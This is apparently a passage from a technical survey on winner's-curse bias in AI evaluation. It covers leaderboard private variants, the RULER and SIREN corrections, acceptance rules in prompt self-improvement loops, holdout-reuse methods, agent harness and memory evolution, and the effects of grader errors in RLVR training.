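A published score may be the best of several, with the others left unpublished. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where users write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a rating for each model. Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

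"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test many variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants there in a single month before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest rating would on average exceed its true value by about 2.0 times the standard error of a single rating. The actual gain in a published rating also depends on how much the variants differed and how many votes each received.

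Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit each provider to perhaps three variants at a time. With three equally good variants, the excess falls to about 0.85 standard errors. Publishing every score would help even without a limit, since readers could see how many candidates there were and how widely their ratings varied. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this interest.

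Private testing can also improve a rating without luck. Companies use the votes and prompts to learn which answers the site's users prefer. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. More votes on the same model would confirm such a gain, but the gain may not carry over to other uses.

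Comparisons between teams are distorted when one team tries more candidates than another. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, one team reported the best of 50 candidates and a rival reported the best of three. All 53 candidates were equally good, but the team with 50 reported the higher score 94.0% of the time. Readers therefore need to know how many candidates each team tried, as well as the scores.

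### Fresh runs and fresh items

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner and then measure it again. Rerunning it on the same items removes only the bias from lucky runs, while testing it on new items also removes the bias from its fit to the items used to select it.

Suppose a developer tests ten new versions of the system in the 500-item example, and none is better than the incumbent across the whole population of similar items. Each version always solves about 30 items that the incumbent never solves, and always fails about 30 that the incumbent always solves. The 500 items will favour some versions by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.55 points. Run noise has a standard deviation of 1.41 points, so the combined σ is 2.10 and the winner's expected lead is 3.2 points.

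| How the developer measures the winner | Average lead over the incumbent's true rate |
|---|---|
| The single run that decided the choice | 3.2 points |
| Fresh runs on the same 500 items | 1.8 points |
| Fresh items | 0 |

Extra runs on the 500 items would not reduce the 1.8-point lead, because it is real on those items, though it does not extend to others.

The developer should leave the run used to choose the winner out of the final average. Averaging it with one fresh run leaves half of the luck from run noise in the result. The incumbent needs fresh runs too, especially if it won an earlier comparison, because its old score may contain the same bias. If the developer dislikes the fresh result and moves on to the runner-up, the check becomes another round of selection, which makes the next result less trustworthy.

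Holding items back makes the choice between candidates less reliable. If the developer chooses on 250 items instead of 500, run noise rises from 1.41 to 2.00 points. For ten candidates whose true rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner's expected true lead then falls from 0.89 to 0.69 points. Schneider and colleagues cite a study of 118 datasets in which reserving a separate set for the final choice made the chosen models worse, because it left less data for the search. A developer with few items has to decide how much performance to give up for a trustworthy measurement.

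### Adjusting a leaderboard

Readers of a leaderboard usually cannot obtain fresh items, but they can estimate the winner's curse if item-by-item results are public. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, propose a method called RULER, which imitates the selection by drawing smaller benchmarks from the existing one. For SWE-bench Verified it works as follows:

1. Arrange the results in a table with one row for each of the 500 tasks and one column for each of the 173 models.
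2. Draw 268 rows at random, allowing repeats. Whole rows keep each task's results together, which preserves the tendency of models to fail the same hard tasks.
3. Rank the models by their scores on the drawn tasks.
4. For each rank, subtract the score that the model in that position has on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn tasks.
5. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences for each rank.
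6. Multiply each average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a smaller set of tasks produces more noise.
7. Subtract the result from the published score at that rank.

The number of rows is N^0.9, rounded down. An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500, but it can fail when models' scores are very close because it treats the small gaps between their published scores as real. Drawing fewer rows makes the noise larger relative to those gaps, so nearly tied models swap ranks more often.

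In February 2026, two systems shared first place on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%. RULER reduces both scores by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. If all 173 models were equally good and their errors were independent, the formula for the winner's curse would give a reduction of almost 5 points. RULER's adjustment is much smaller because only a few models were close to the top and many of their results were correlated. In a separate check that varied how tasks from the same code repository entered the draws, the adjustment was between 1.12 and 1.20 points.

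An adjustment of 0.9 points is large compared with the usual increase in the top score. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

The same draws show how uncertain the ranking is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of draws, and the third-placed model in 26.4%. For each model, RULER reports a range of ranks covering at least 80% of the draws. For both leaders, that range is first to sixth.

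RULER then groups models into tiers. Starting from the top, it adds the next model as long as the ranges of all the models in the tier share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, the first tier contains 13 of the 173 models. It grows to 24 models when the ranges cover 95% of the draws and to 29 when they cover 99%. Models in the same tier may still differ in quality, but the benchmark cannot determine their order.

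Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues applied RULER to 14 benchmarks, including these five.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjusted score | Models in first tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20% | 78.30% | 13 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.30% | 43.43% | 4 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.00% | 65.93% | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78% | 82.93% | 19 |
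| WildBench v2 (judged answers) | 988 | 63 | 79.81% | 79.71% | 2 |

The largest adjustments were on the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks. The winner's curse shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

To check the method, they split each benchmark's tasks at random into two halves, 200 times. They ranked the models and calculated the adjustment on one half, then scored the same models on the other. The winner's unadjusted score on the first half was too high by an average of 2.38 points across the benchmarks. The adjustment reduced the average error to 0.73 points. The winner's curse is about 1.4 times as large on half a benchmark as on the full one, so 2.38 points overstates the usual error on a complete leaderboard.

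A simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true rates were known, gave similar results. The adjustment reduced the average excess in the winner's score from 1.41 to 0.21 points, but the typical (root-mean-square) error on a single simulated leaderboard fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. RULER removes most of the average bias across many leaderboards, but it cannot measure how lucky a particular winner was.

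RULER uses the published answers as they are and states that variation from generating new answers needs separate study. If each model attempted each task once, and its luck was independent between tasks, drawing rows captures both run noise and item noise but cannot separate them. RULER also cannot correct for private variants, because the table contains only the systems that companies chose to submit.

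### Scoring the whole search

Zhang and colleagues ask what performance to expect from the whole procedure of searching for a prompt and then deploying the result. Their method, SIREN, begins when the search has finished:

1. Freeze the shortlist of candidates that the search produced.
2. Take a pool of items that the search never used, and split it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
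3. Score every candidate on the scoring half, and turn the scores into weights that favour the higher ones.
4. Score every candidate on the held-out half, and take the weighted average of the results.
5. Repeat with ten different splits and average the ten results.

Each split uses separate items to set the weights and to compute the held-out result, so luck in the weighting does not inflate the result. Across the ten splits, every item is used for both purposes, which wastes less data than a single split.

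SIREN estimates its uncertainty with a bootstrap. For each item, it calculates how much that item influenced the final estimate, both directly, through the held-out results, and indirectly, through the weights. It then multiplies these influences by random numbers and adds them up, repeating this thousands of times to measure how much the estimate could vary with a different pool of items. This takes milliseconds and needs no new search. Using the same random numbers for several systems tested on the same items allows valid comparisons between them.

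The main experiments used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They applied two prompt-search methods (random search and DSPy, an automatic prompt optimiser) to eleven openly available models at four budgets, giving 176 combinations across the two subjects. The table compares the scores from two reporting methods with a reference value. Zhang and colleagues calculated the reference value by applying SIREN's weighting rule to 100,000 random splits.

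| Subject and search method | Highest score minus reference | SIREN minus reference |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 points | −0.01 points |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 points | −0.05 points |
| Law, random search | +1.90 points | +0.08 points |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 points | −0.20 points |

The choice of method often changed the conclusion about whether the search had improved on the default prompt. SIREN's conclusion matched the reference in 167 of the 176 combinations, and the conclusion from using the highest score matched it in 109.

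These results are weaker evidence of the winner's curse than they seem, because the reference is the value that SIREN is designed to estimate, which is a weighted average over the shortlist. Each candidate's weight is proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is its score between 0 and 1, and τ, which was 1 in the experiments, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If one of ten candidates scores 65% and the others 60%, the best one gets a weight of only 10.5%, compared with 10% under equal weighting. The reference is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist. A developer who deploys only the best prompt can expect to do better than that average, so much of the 1 to 3 points may be a real advantage.

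| τ | Weight of the candidate that scores 65% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 15.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.3% |

Zhang and colleagues address this in an appendix, where they compare each method with the expected result of its own deployment rule. In that comparison, the highest score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24, and both led to the right verdict on the default prompt in 165 of the 176 combinations. But the comparison treats each prompt's score on the full pool as its true value, so it cannot detect luck in those scores. Neither comparison measures how far the best prompt's score would fall on new items.

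SIREN's theoretical guarantee also depends on smooth weights, which change gradually as scores change. Always choosing the top scorer breaks this condition, because a tiny change in scores can switch the winner. When Zhang and colleagues simulated two candidates of similar quality, nominal 95% intervals for a rule that picks the top scorer contained the rule's true value as little as 89.8% of the time. With smooth weights, the intervals contained the true value between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time. Reducing τ makes the estimate more relevant to a developer who deploys one prompt, but it also brings the method closer to always choosing the top scorer, which makes its intervals less reliable.

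SIREN's 95% intervals remained accurate when results varied between runs. In one test, each of five prompts was run ten times on 1,001 law questions at a temperature of 1.0, and 11.6% of the prompt-question pairs produced both right and wrong answers. The intervals covered the target 95.05% of the time. The estimates were less precise with a small pool, differing from the reference by an average of about 1.4 points in a programming test with 64 reporting tasks.

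The guarantee applies only to the shortlist from one completed search, not to what another search would find. Zhang and colleagues repeated a search with five samples of development items and two random seeds for each. SIREN's weighted rule for the original shortlist scored 0.47 points below the average score of the prompts that the repeated searches returned, with a 95% interval from 2.98 points below to 1.89 points above. That interval is too wide to show whether the two agree to within a point. To claim that its search method works better than another, a team therefore has to repeat the search itself with new development items and score each result on items that the search did not use.

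## Deciding which changes to keep when the same items are reused

SIREN measures a search after it has finished, but prompt optimisers and self-improving agents also have to decide, many times during a search, whether to keep a change. The usual loop has four steps:

1. A language model reads the current version of a prompt, program or agent, often with examples of its failures, and writes one or more new versions.
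2. The loop scores these candidates on the selection set.
3. If the best candidate scores higher than the incumbent, it replaces the incumbent. Otherwise the incumbent stays.
4. The loop returns to step 1, usually with the same selection items.

The rule in step 3 is greedy acceptance, and one pass through the steps is a generation.

### How luck builds up

A version's inflation is the amount by which its score on the selection set exceeds its true success rate. When a loop compares a candidate with the incumbent:

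measured gain = true gain + candidate's inflation − incumbent's inflation

Greedy acceptance therefore favours candidates with inflated scores as well as better ones. Adding up the measured gains over a whole run cancels the inflation of every intermediate version, so the total overstates the real gain by the final version's inflation minus the starting version's.

Suppose a loop uses the 500-item benchmark with run noise of 1.41 points and stores the incumbent's score instead of measuring it again. If the first ten candidates are exactly as good as the starting version, the incumbent's score will be the best of 11, which is on average 2.2 points too high. A candidate that is truly 2 points better would have beaten the starting version 84% of the time, but it beats the incumbent's inflated score only 44% of the time. When a lucky score blocks later improvements in this way, it is called lock-in.

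Lock-in also blocks bad changes. A candidate that is truly 2 points worse had a 16% chance of beating the starting version, but has less than a 1% chance of beating the incumbent's inflated score. Whether lock-in does more harm than good therefore depends on how many of the proposed changes are improvements.

Rerunning the current best version before each comparison would remove the inflation in its score caused by a lucky run, but not the inflation caused by a good fit to the particular items used for selection.

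### Hu and Tang's experiments

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) tested such loops on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters rewrote their own instructions, starting from one sentence such as "Classify the question." In each generation, the model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The selection set had between 16 and 256 items and stayed the same throughout a run. Hu and Tang measured the true gain on 600 held-out items.

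In some exploratory runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out items. On TREC, at least three quarters of first-generation rewrites improved on the one-sentence instruction. In later generations, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

For the main study, they fixed the design and five hypotheses in a dated plan before the first run. They drew new held-out items and ran each loop eight times. The mistakes shown to the model now came from a separate pool of 256 items, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. They wrote the analysis script ten minutes after launching the runs, when 16 of the 336 had finished.

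The table gives the results for greedy acceptance. Excess means the final selection-set score minus held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Excess, 16 items | Excess, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 points | 24.2 points | 17.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
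| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

As Hu and Tang had predicted, the excess fell from 13–20 points to 1–5 when the selection set was larger. The fall was statistically significant in three of the four settings, but not on Banking77 (p = 0.058).

The results gave less support to their other hypotheses. They expected a larger selection set to produce larger held-out gains, which happened with both models on TREC but not on GSM8K, where the difference was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2. They also expected greedy loops with 16 items to lower Banking77 accuracy, because three exploratory runs had lost an average of 5.4 points. The eight new runs lost only 0.6 points on average, well within the noise, while their selection-set scores rose by 12.5 points. The last two hypotheses, that stricter acceptance rules would beat greedy acceptance, also failed.

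The runs showed signs of lock-in. Hu and Tang extended the winner's-curse formula for a single choice to candidates that share an incumbent, and used it to predict how far the measured gains of accepted changes would exceed their gains on fresh items. With 16 items, the excess for changes accepted in the first generation averaged 9.1 points, close to the predicted 9.0, although predictions for individual settings were off by several points. For changes accepted against an incumbent that had itself been selected, the excess averaged 5.2 points, well below the predicted 9.7. An inflated incumbent score would have this effect, since a candidate needs more than ordinary luck to beat it.

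It is less clear whether lock-in made these loops miss any real improvements. In the exploratory runs, 14% of late candidates scored up to 1.8 points higher than the incumbent on held-out items, and the loops accepted almost none of them. But 1.8 points is about the standard error of that measurement, so many of these candidates may have been no better than the incumbent.

A loop can avoid carrying over luck in the incumbent's score by drawing a new selection set in each generation. Hu and Tang tried this in three TREC runs with 64 items. The loops accepted 33 changes, compared with 16 when the set stayed the same, and the average held-out gain was 14.4 points rather than 21.3. This was one small exploratory comparison, but the result is plausible when most proposals are harmful, because each new set gives a bad change another chance to be accepted by luck.

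### Stronger starting points and two prompt optimisers

Much of the gain on TREC came from replacing a very poor starting instruction, so Hu and Tang ran further loops with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from instructions that its earlier runs had produced. With 16 items, the reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points. With 256 items, the reported gains averaged 6.0 and 3.6 points, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.6 and 2.0. These averages cover eight runs. Hu and Tang added four of them after seeing the first results, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory.

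They also examined two widely used prompt optimisers. GEPA has a model reflect on failures and revise the prompt, then returns the version with the best validation score. MIPROv2 generates a fixed pool of instructions and searches among them with Bayesian optimisation. Both use the validation set as the selection set.

| Optimiser and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
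|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 points | 18.5 points | 17.0 points | 19.0 points |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 items, validation scores overstated GEPA's gain on TREC by 26.5 points and MIPROv2's gain on Banking77 by 6.6. This matters to a developer who takes an optimiser's validation score as the result. It does not cast doubt on GEPA's published results, which came from separate test sets.

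Using 256 validation items instead of 16 doubled MIPROv2's true gain on TREC but did not detectably help GEPA. MIPROv2 chose from almost the same instructions in both cases, so it chose better with 256 items, though this took 16 times as much evaluation. GEPA had a fixed budget of 2,250 evaluations, which allowed a pool of only nine programs with 256 items, compared with 91 with 16 items. A developer with a fixed budget has to balance scoring candidates accurately against trying more of them.

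### Rules for accepting a change

As in McNemar's test, a candidate's lead depends only on its wins (items only it solves) and its losses (items only the incumbent solves). Greedy acceptance keeps a candidate with more wins than losses. Several other rules require stronger evidence.

The exact paired test, a version of McNemar's test, calculates how often a fair coin would produce at least the observed number of wins in as many tosses as there were wins and losses. At the usual 5% level, five wins and no losses are enough, since five heads in a row have a probability of 3.1%. Six wins and one loss are not enough (6.3%), but seven wins and one loss are (3.5%).

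Select-then-confirm splits the selection items in half. The loop chooses the best candidate on one half and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other. The candidate is therefore confirmed on items that weren't used to choose it, but each step uses only half of the items.

A Bayesian threshold takes account of how good proposals usually are. Let μ be the average true effect of a proposed change, s the standard deviation of true effects, and e the standard deviation of the noise in a measured gain. If the candidates' errors are independent, the rule with the best expected result for a single decision accepts a measured gain above

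−μ × e² / s².

In Hu and Tang's pilot runs with the 1.5B model on TREC, μ was −9.4 points after the first generation and s was 7.1. With a typical noise variance of 0.1 per item, the threshold is 11.7 points for 16 items, 2.9 for 64 and 0.7 for 256. At all three sizes, this means a net lead of two items. The version Hu and Tang tested also allows for the error that candidates share because they are all compared with the same incumbent.

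ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a betting test, which works as follows:

1. Start with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. Score the candidate and the incumbent on the same items, one at a time, and skip items on which they agree.
3. Bet half the stake on the candidate at every disagreement. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a loss halves it.
4. Accept the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20. Reject it if the items run out first.

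If the two versions are equally good, the bets are fair and the expected stake stays at 1. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, or 5%, because otherwise the expected stake would exceed 1. PACE is therefore a sequential test, which can stop early but needs more evidence than a test with a fixed sample size. Seven straight wins bring the stake to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so PACE needs at least eight wins.

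| Losses so far | Wins needed: greedy | Bayesian threshold (TREC example) | Exact paired test | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 11 |

The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so if a loop tests 100 useless candidates, PACE may accept up to five on average. The guarantee also assumes that the items are fresh and that the candidate was chosen without looking at them. Hu and Tang point out that choosing the best of several candidates before the test breaks that assumption, as does reusing the items in later generations.

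### PACE's results

ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, in loops that revised the models' prompts using 40 selection items, and checked each accepted change on 120 separate items. In this study, a change counts as false if it did not raise accuracy on those 120 items, and as harmful if it lowered it.

In the first test, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it would greatly raise accuracy. Greedy acceptance kept about three changes per run on GSM8K, of which 30% to 42% were false and 10% to 33% harmful. PACE accepted only the one large improvement in all five runs with each model. An ordinary paired test did equally well. With the 1.5B model, accuracy rose by 57 points under both PACE and greedy acceptance. With the 3B model, it rose by 74 points under PACE and 54 under greedy acceptance, but the greedy results had a standard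 deviation of 30 points across runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

In the second test, no large improvement was available, and the models' answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which made the scores noisier. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false, while PACE kept fewer than one per run. Under greedy acceptance, the 0.5B model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, but the 3B model lost none even though every accepted change counted as false. Changes that leave accuracy the same also count as false, and 120 items are too few to detect a small improvement, so the rate of false acceptance is a poor measure of how much damage the changes did.

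PACE's caution puts it further behind greedy acceptance when the available gain is smaller. In a version of the first test with a milder planted instruction, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE gained 14.

### Single decisions and whole runs

Hu and Tang compared the rules on isolated decisions before testing them in complete loops. They took candidates from the exploratory runs, applied each rule to them using freshly drawn items, and measured the effect of each decision on other held-out items.

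| Rule | Average effect per decision, 16 items | Average effect per decision, 128 items |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.47 points | +0.50 points |
| Exact paired test, 5% level | +0.06 | +0.49 |
| Select-then-confirm | +0.06 | +0.55 |
| PACE | +0.02 | +0.43 |
| Bayesian threshold | +0.28 | +0.66 |

With 16 items, greedy acceptance made the system worse on average, and the stricter rules avoided this mainly by accepting fewer changes. PACE rarely accepted anything, because 16 items seldom produce eight more wins than losses. With 128 items, the choice of rule mattered much less.

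The stricter rules lost their advantage in complete runs that reused the selection set. These are the average held-out gains after 20 generations with 16 items.

| Model and task | Greedy | Exact paired test | Select-then-confirm | Bayesian threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 points | 6.3 points | 15.8 points | 12.4 points |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
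| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

Across the four settings, the Bayesian threshold ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (p = 0.06) and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below it (p = 0.19). These differences are inconclusive, but they do not support the hypothesis that the two rules would do better than greedy acceptance. The Bayesian rule did worst on GSM8K, where its estimate of typical effects came from a single pilot run.

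Hu and Tang did not test PACE itself in complete runs. In the exploratory study, they used a related betting test that adjusts the size of its bets. On TREC with 64 items, this test gained 16.0 points for the 1.5B model and 5.9 for the 7B model, while greedy acceptance gained 17.8 and 15.4. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things in different loops. ZayxShawn's main result is about the share of accepted changes that were false, and Hu and Tang's is about final accuracy. A strict rule can keep that share low and still end with poor accuracy. With 16 items and the 1.5B model on TREC, the exact paired test accepted two changes in eight runs, neither of them harmful. Greedy acceptance kept 22, four of them harmful, and ended with more than twice the gain.

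ZayxShawn's loops also had either one very large improvement to find or almost none, so a strict rule would miss little. On TREC, the Qwen2.5 models made about half or more of their gain after the first generation, and the stricter tests missed many of those later improvements.

Whether a loop rescores the incumbent probably matters as well. Hu and Tang's loops scored each instruction once on each item and stored the result, so an incumbent that scored well by luck kept its high score and was harder to replace. PACE scores both versions for every comparison, and ZayxShawn's greedy loops probably did too. If those greedy loops had used stored scores, they would have accepted a change only when it beat every earlier score. With 50 equally good candidates, that happens only about 3.5 times on average, but the loops accepted 13 to 21 changes. Greedy acceptance therefore probably needs more restraint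 in loops that rescore the incumbent, because they lack much of the protection that lock-in provides.

### Limiting what a loop learns from its items

Another approach is to limit the information the loop receives about the items used to evaluate its changes. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a way to use one held-out set many times. The method, Thresholdout, compares a candidate's average score on the development data with its average on the held-out set. If the two are close, the developer learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, the developer receives the held-out average with random noise added.

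Suppose the threshold is 3 points. If a candidate scores 66% on the development items and 64% on the held-out items, the developer only receives confirmation of the 66%. If it scored 58% on the held-out items instead, the developer would see a figure near 58%. Thresholdout also adds noise to the comparison with the threshold, so that no single held-out item can influence the answer much.

Limited feedback helps because the search can adapt less closely to the items. If a loop asks 20 yes-or-no questions, there are about a million possible sequences of answers, each of which may lead to a different final version. If at most three answers are "yes", there are only 1,351 sequences. A standard bound then guarantees, with 95% probability, that the final version's score on 500 items is within 10.4 points of its true rate. For one version fixed in advance, the same bound gives 6.1 points.

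This argument fails if the loop also shows the model the items it got wrong, as many prompt optimisers do, because those examples reveal far more than a yes or no. Hu and Tang avoid this problem by keeping a separate pool of mistakes. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but only if the developer's candidates rarely overfit. Each candidate that overfits counts towards a much smaller limit.

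*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies the same idea to machine-learning competitions, where teams submit answers repeatedly and see their scores. The Ladder shows a new score, rounded to a multiple of a set margin, only if it beats the team's previous best by that margin. Otherwise the team sees its old score again, so it can't use small lucky gains to guide its next submission. With a margin of 2 points and a previous best of 60%, a submission that scores 61.5% leaves the displayed score at 60%, and one that scores 62.7% raises it to 62%.

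The worst possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions with ordinary public scores, but only with a power of that number's logarithm under the Ladder. In a simulated attack designed to inflate the score, the Ladder's bias stayed small while an ordinary leaderboard's bias grew quickly. On submissions from a real competition, the Ladder's ranking did not differ significantly from the original, but that competition had shown little overfitting.

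The guarantee is too weak to be much use on a typical AI benchmark. For 20 submissions on 500 items, Blum and Hardt's theorem guarantees an error below about 39 points with 95% probability, even with the best choice of margin. The actual error will usually be far smaller, but the theorem does not show by how much. The Ladder also gives no estimate for submissions that fail to beat the best result so far. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds and to the inverse cube of the permitted error, so halving the error takes eight times as many items.

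Each submission to the Ladder is a fixed list of answers, so it would get the same score if it were scored again. An AI system whose answers vary between runs would produce a new list each time, so its developer would still need repeated runs to estimate its success rate.

### A small audit set

A developer who only wants to know how much a finished run improved the system can simply score the starting and final versions on items kept out of the loop. Hu and Tang did this with 64 items, which takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 needed to score four candidates on 16 items for 20 generations.

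Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the average true gain was 6.2 points. The table compares several ways of estimating it. The typical error is the root-mean-square error of a single estimate.

| Source of the estimate | Extra evaluations | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own scores | 0 | +10.8 points | 15.5 points |
| The loop's own scores, shrunk to allow for noise | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
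| 16 audit items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 audit items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 audit items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The audit removes the average bias, but its typical error with 64 items is still almost as large as the average gain. Error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so reducing that error to 2 points would take about 500 items. An audit is also less useful when the selection set is large. For loops with 256 selection items, the loop's own estimate had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for a 64-item audit, although the loop's estimate was 1.8 points too high on average.

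If a developer continues the loop because the audit result was disappointing, the audit set becomes part of the selection set, as any fresh check would.

### Agents that revise their software or memory

The same problem arises when a loop rewrites an agent's harness (the prompts, tools and control software around the model). In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object that developers often report results on the tasks they used for the search, and do not compare those results with simply making more attempts. The researchers tested three models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with a budget of five attempts per task.

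When a task counted as solved if any of five attempts passed the benchmark's tests, independent attempts with the original harness solved 82.0% of tasks on average, and harness evolution solved 79.0%. With a single attempt, the evolved harness solved 69.7% and the original harness solved 67.6%.

In a separate experiment, Wang, Zhu and colleagues evolved the harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version on ten others and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after. This is evidence against large gains that carry over to new tasks, but a test of 34 tasks with two runs each could easily miss a gain of a few points. Ten tasks are also very few for choosing the best version.

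Harness evolution did better on long games, where the agent revised its harness separately for each game. In the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, players have to discover the rules. The average score of Claude Opus 4.8 on these games rose from 43.3 with a fixed harness to 77.5 with an evolving one, and that of GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Both methods had the same budget, and each score was the best reached during the attempt. These results show that an agent can adapt to a game while playing it, but not that it found a better harness for new games.

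Some agents write notes after each task and use them on later tasks without first checking whether the notes improve results, so an early accident can affect everything that follows. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested two such methods three times each on three web-browsing benchmarks. In 24 comparisons with an agent without memory, the standard deviation between runs rose in 17, fell in five and stayed the same in two. This is suggestive evidence that memory adds variation, because a standard deviation from three runs is very imprecise and both methods were compared with the same baselines.

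The order of the tasks had a clearer effect. WebArena, one of the three benchmarks, orders its tasks roughly from easy to hard by default. In that order, a method called ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points above the agent without memory, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.23). When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank scored about 4.5 points below that agent. Some of the notes recommended programming interfaces that the agent could not use because it had only a web browser. Adding clearer instructions and more feedback to the note-writing step recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling.

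A developer can judge a memory method, like a training method, only by repeating the whole process, starting each time with an empty memory and a different task order.

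## Training on rewards that vary between runs

Unlike prompt optimisers and memory methods, reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters, so a wrong reward can influence the model's answers to every later question.

### From a verdict to a weight update

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model answers a question, a grader checks the answer automatically, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works as follows:

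1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often eight.
2. The grader gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. Each answer receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. The update raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage, and lowers it for a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

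Suppose all eight answers are wrong. A perfect grader gives them all 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the grader accepts one of them by mistake, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The accepted answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. Training then makes every token in the accepted answer more likely, including the faulty reasoning, as strongly as if it were the only right answer among the eight.

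These mistakes matter most on hard items. If a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers at random, about a third of groups with eight wrong answers will contain at least one false positive. A false negative can have just as much effect. If all eight answers are right and the grader rejects one, that answer gets −2.65. If the grader rejects the only right answer in a group, all rewards are zero and the model cannot learn from that answer.

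When errors are random, a different wrong answer gets the reward each time, so over many groups the mistaken updates push in different directions and largely cancel out.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Let a be the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and b the false negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer earns an average reward of 1 − b and a wrong one earns a, so the difference is

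J = 1 − a − b.

Suppose a grader gives 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to those it rejects. It wrongly accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a fraction b of right ones. If a is 10% and b is 20%, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1, so the difference, J = 1 − a − b, is 0.7. If a + b equals 1, the grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and its rewards don't show which are right. If a + b exceeds 1, wrong answers earn more on average and training favours them.

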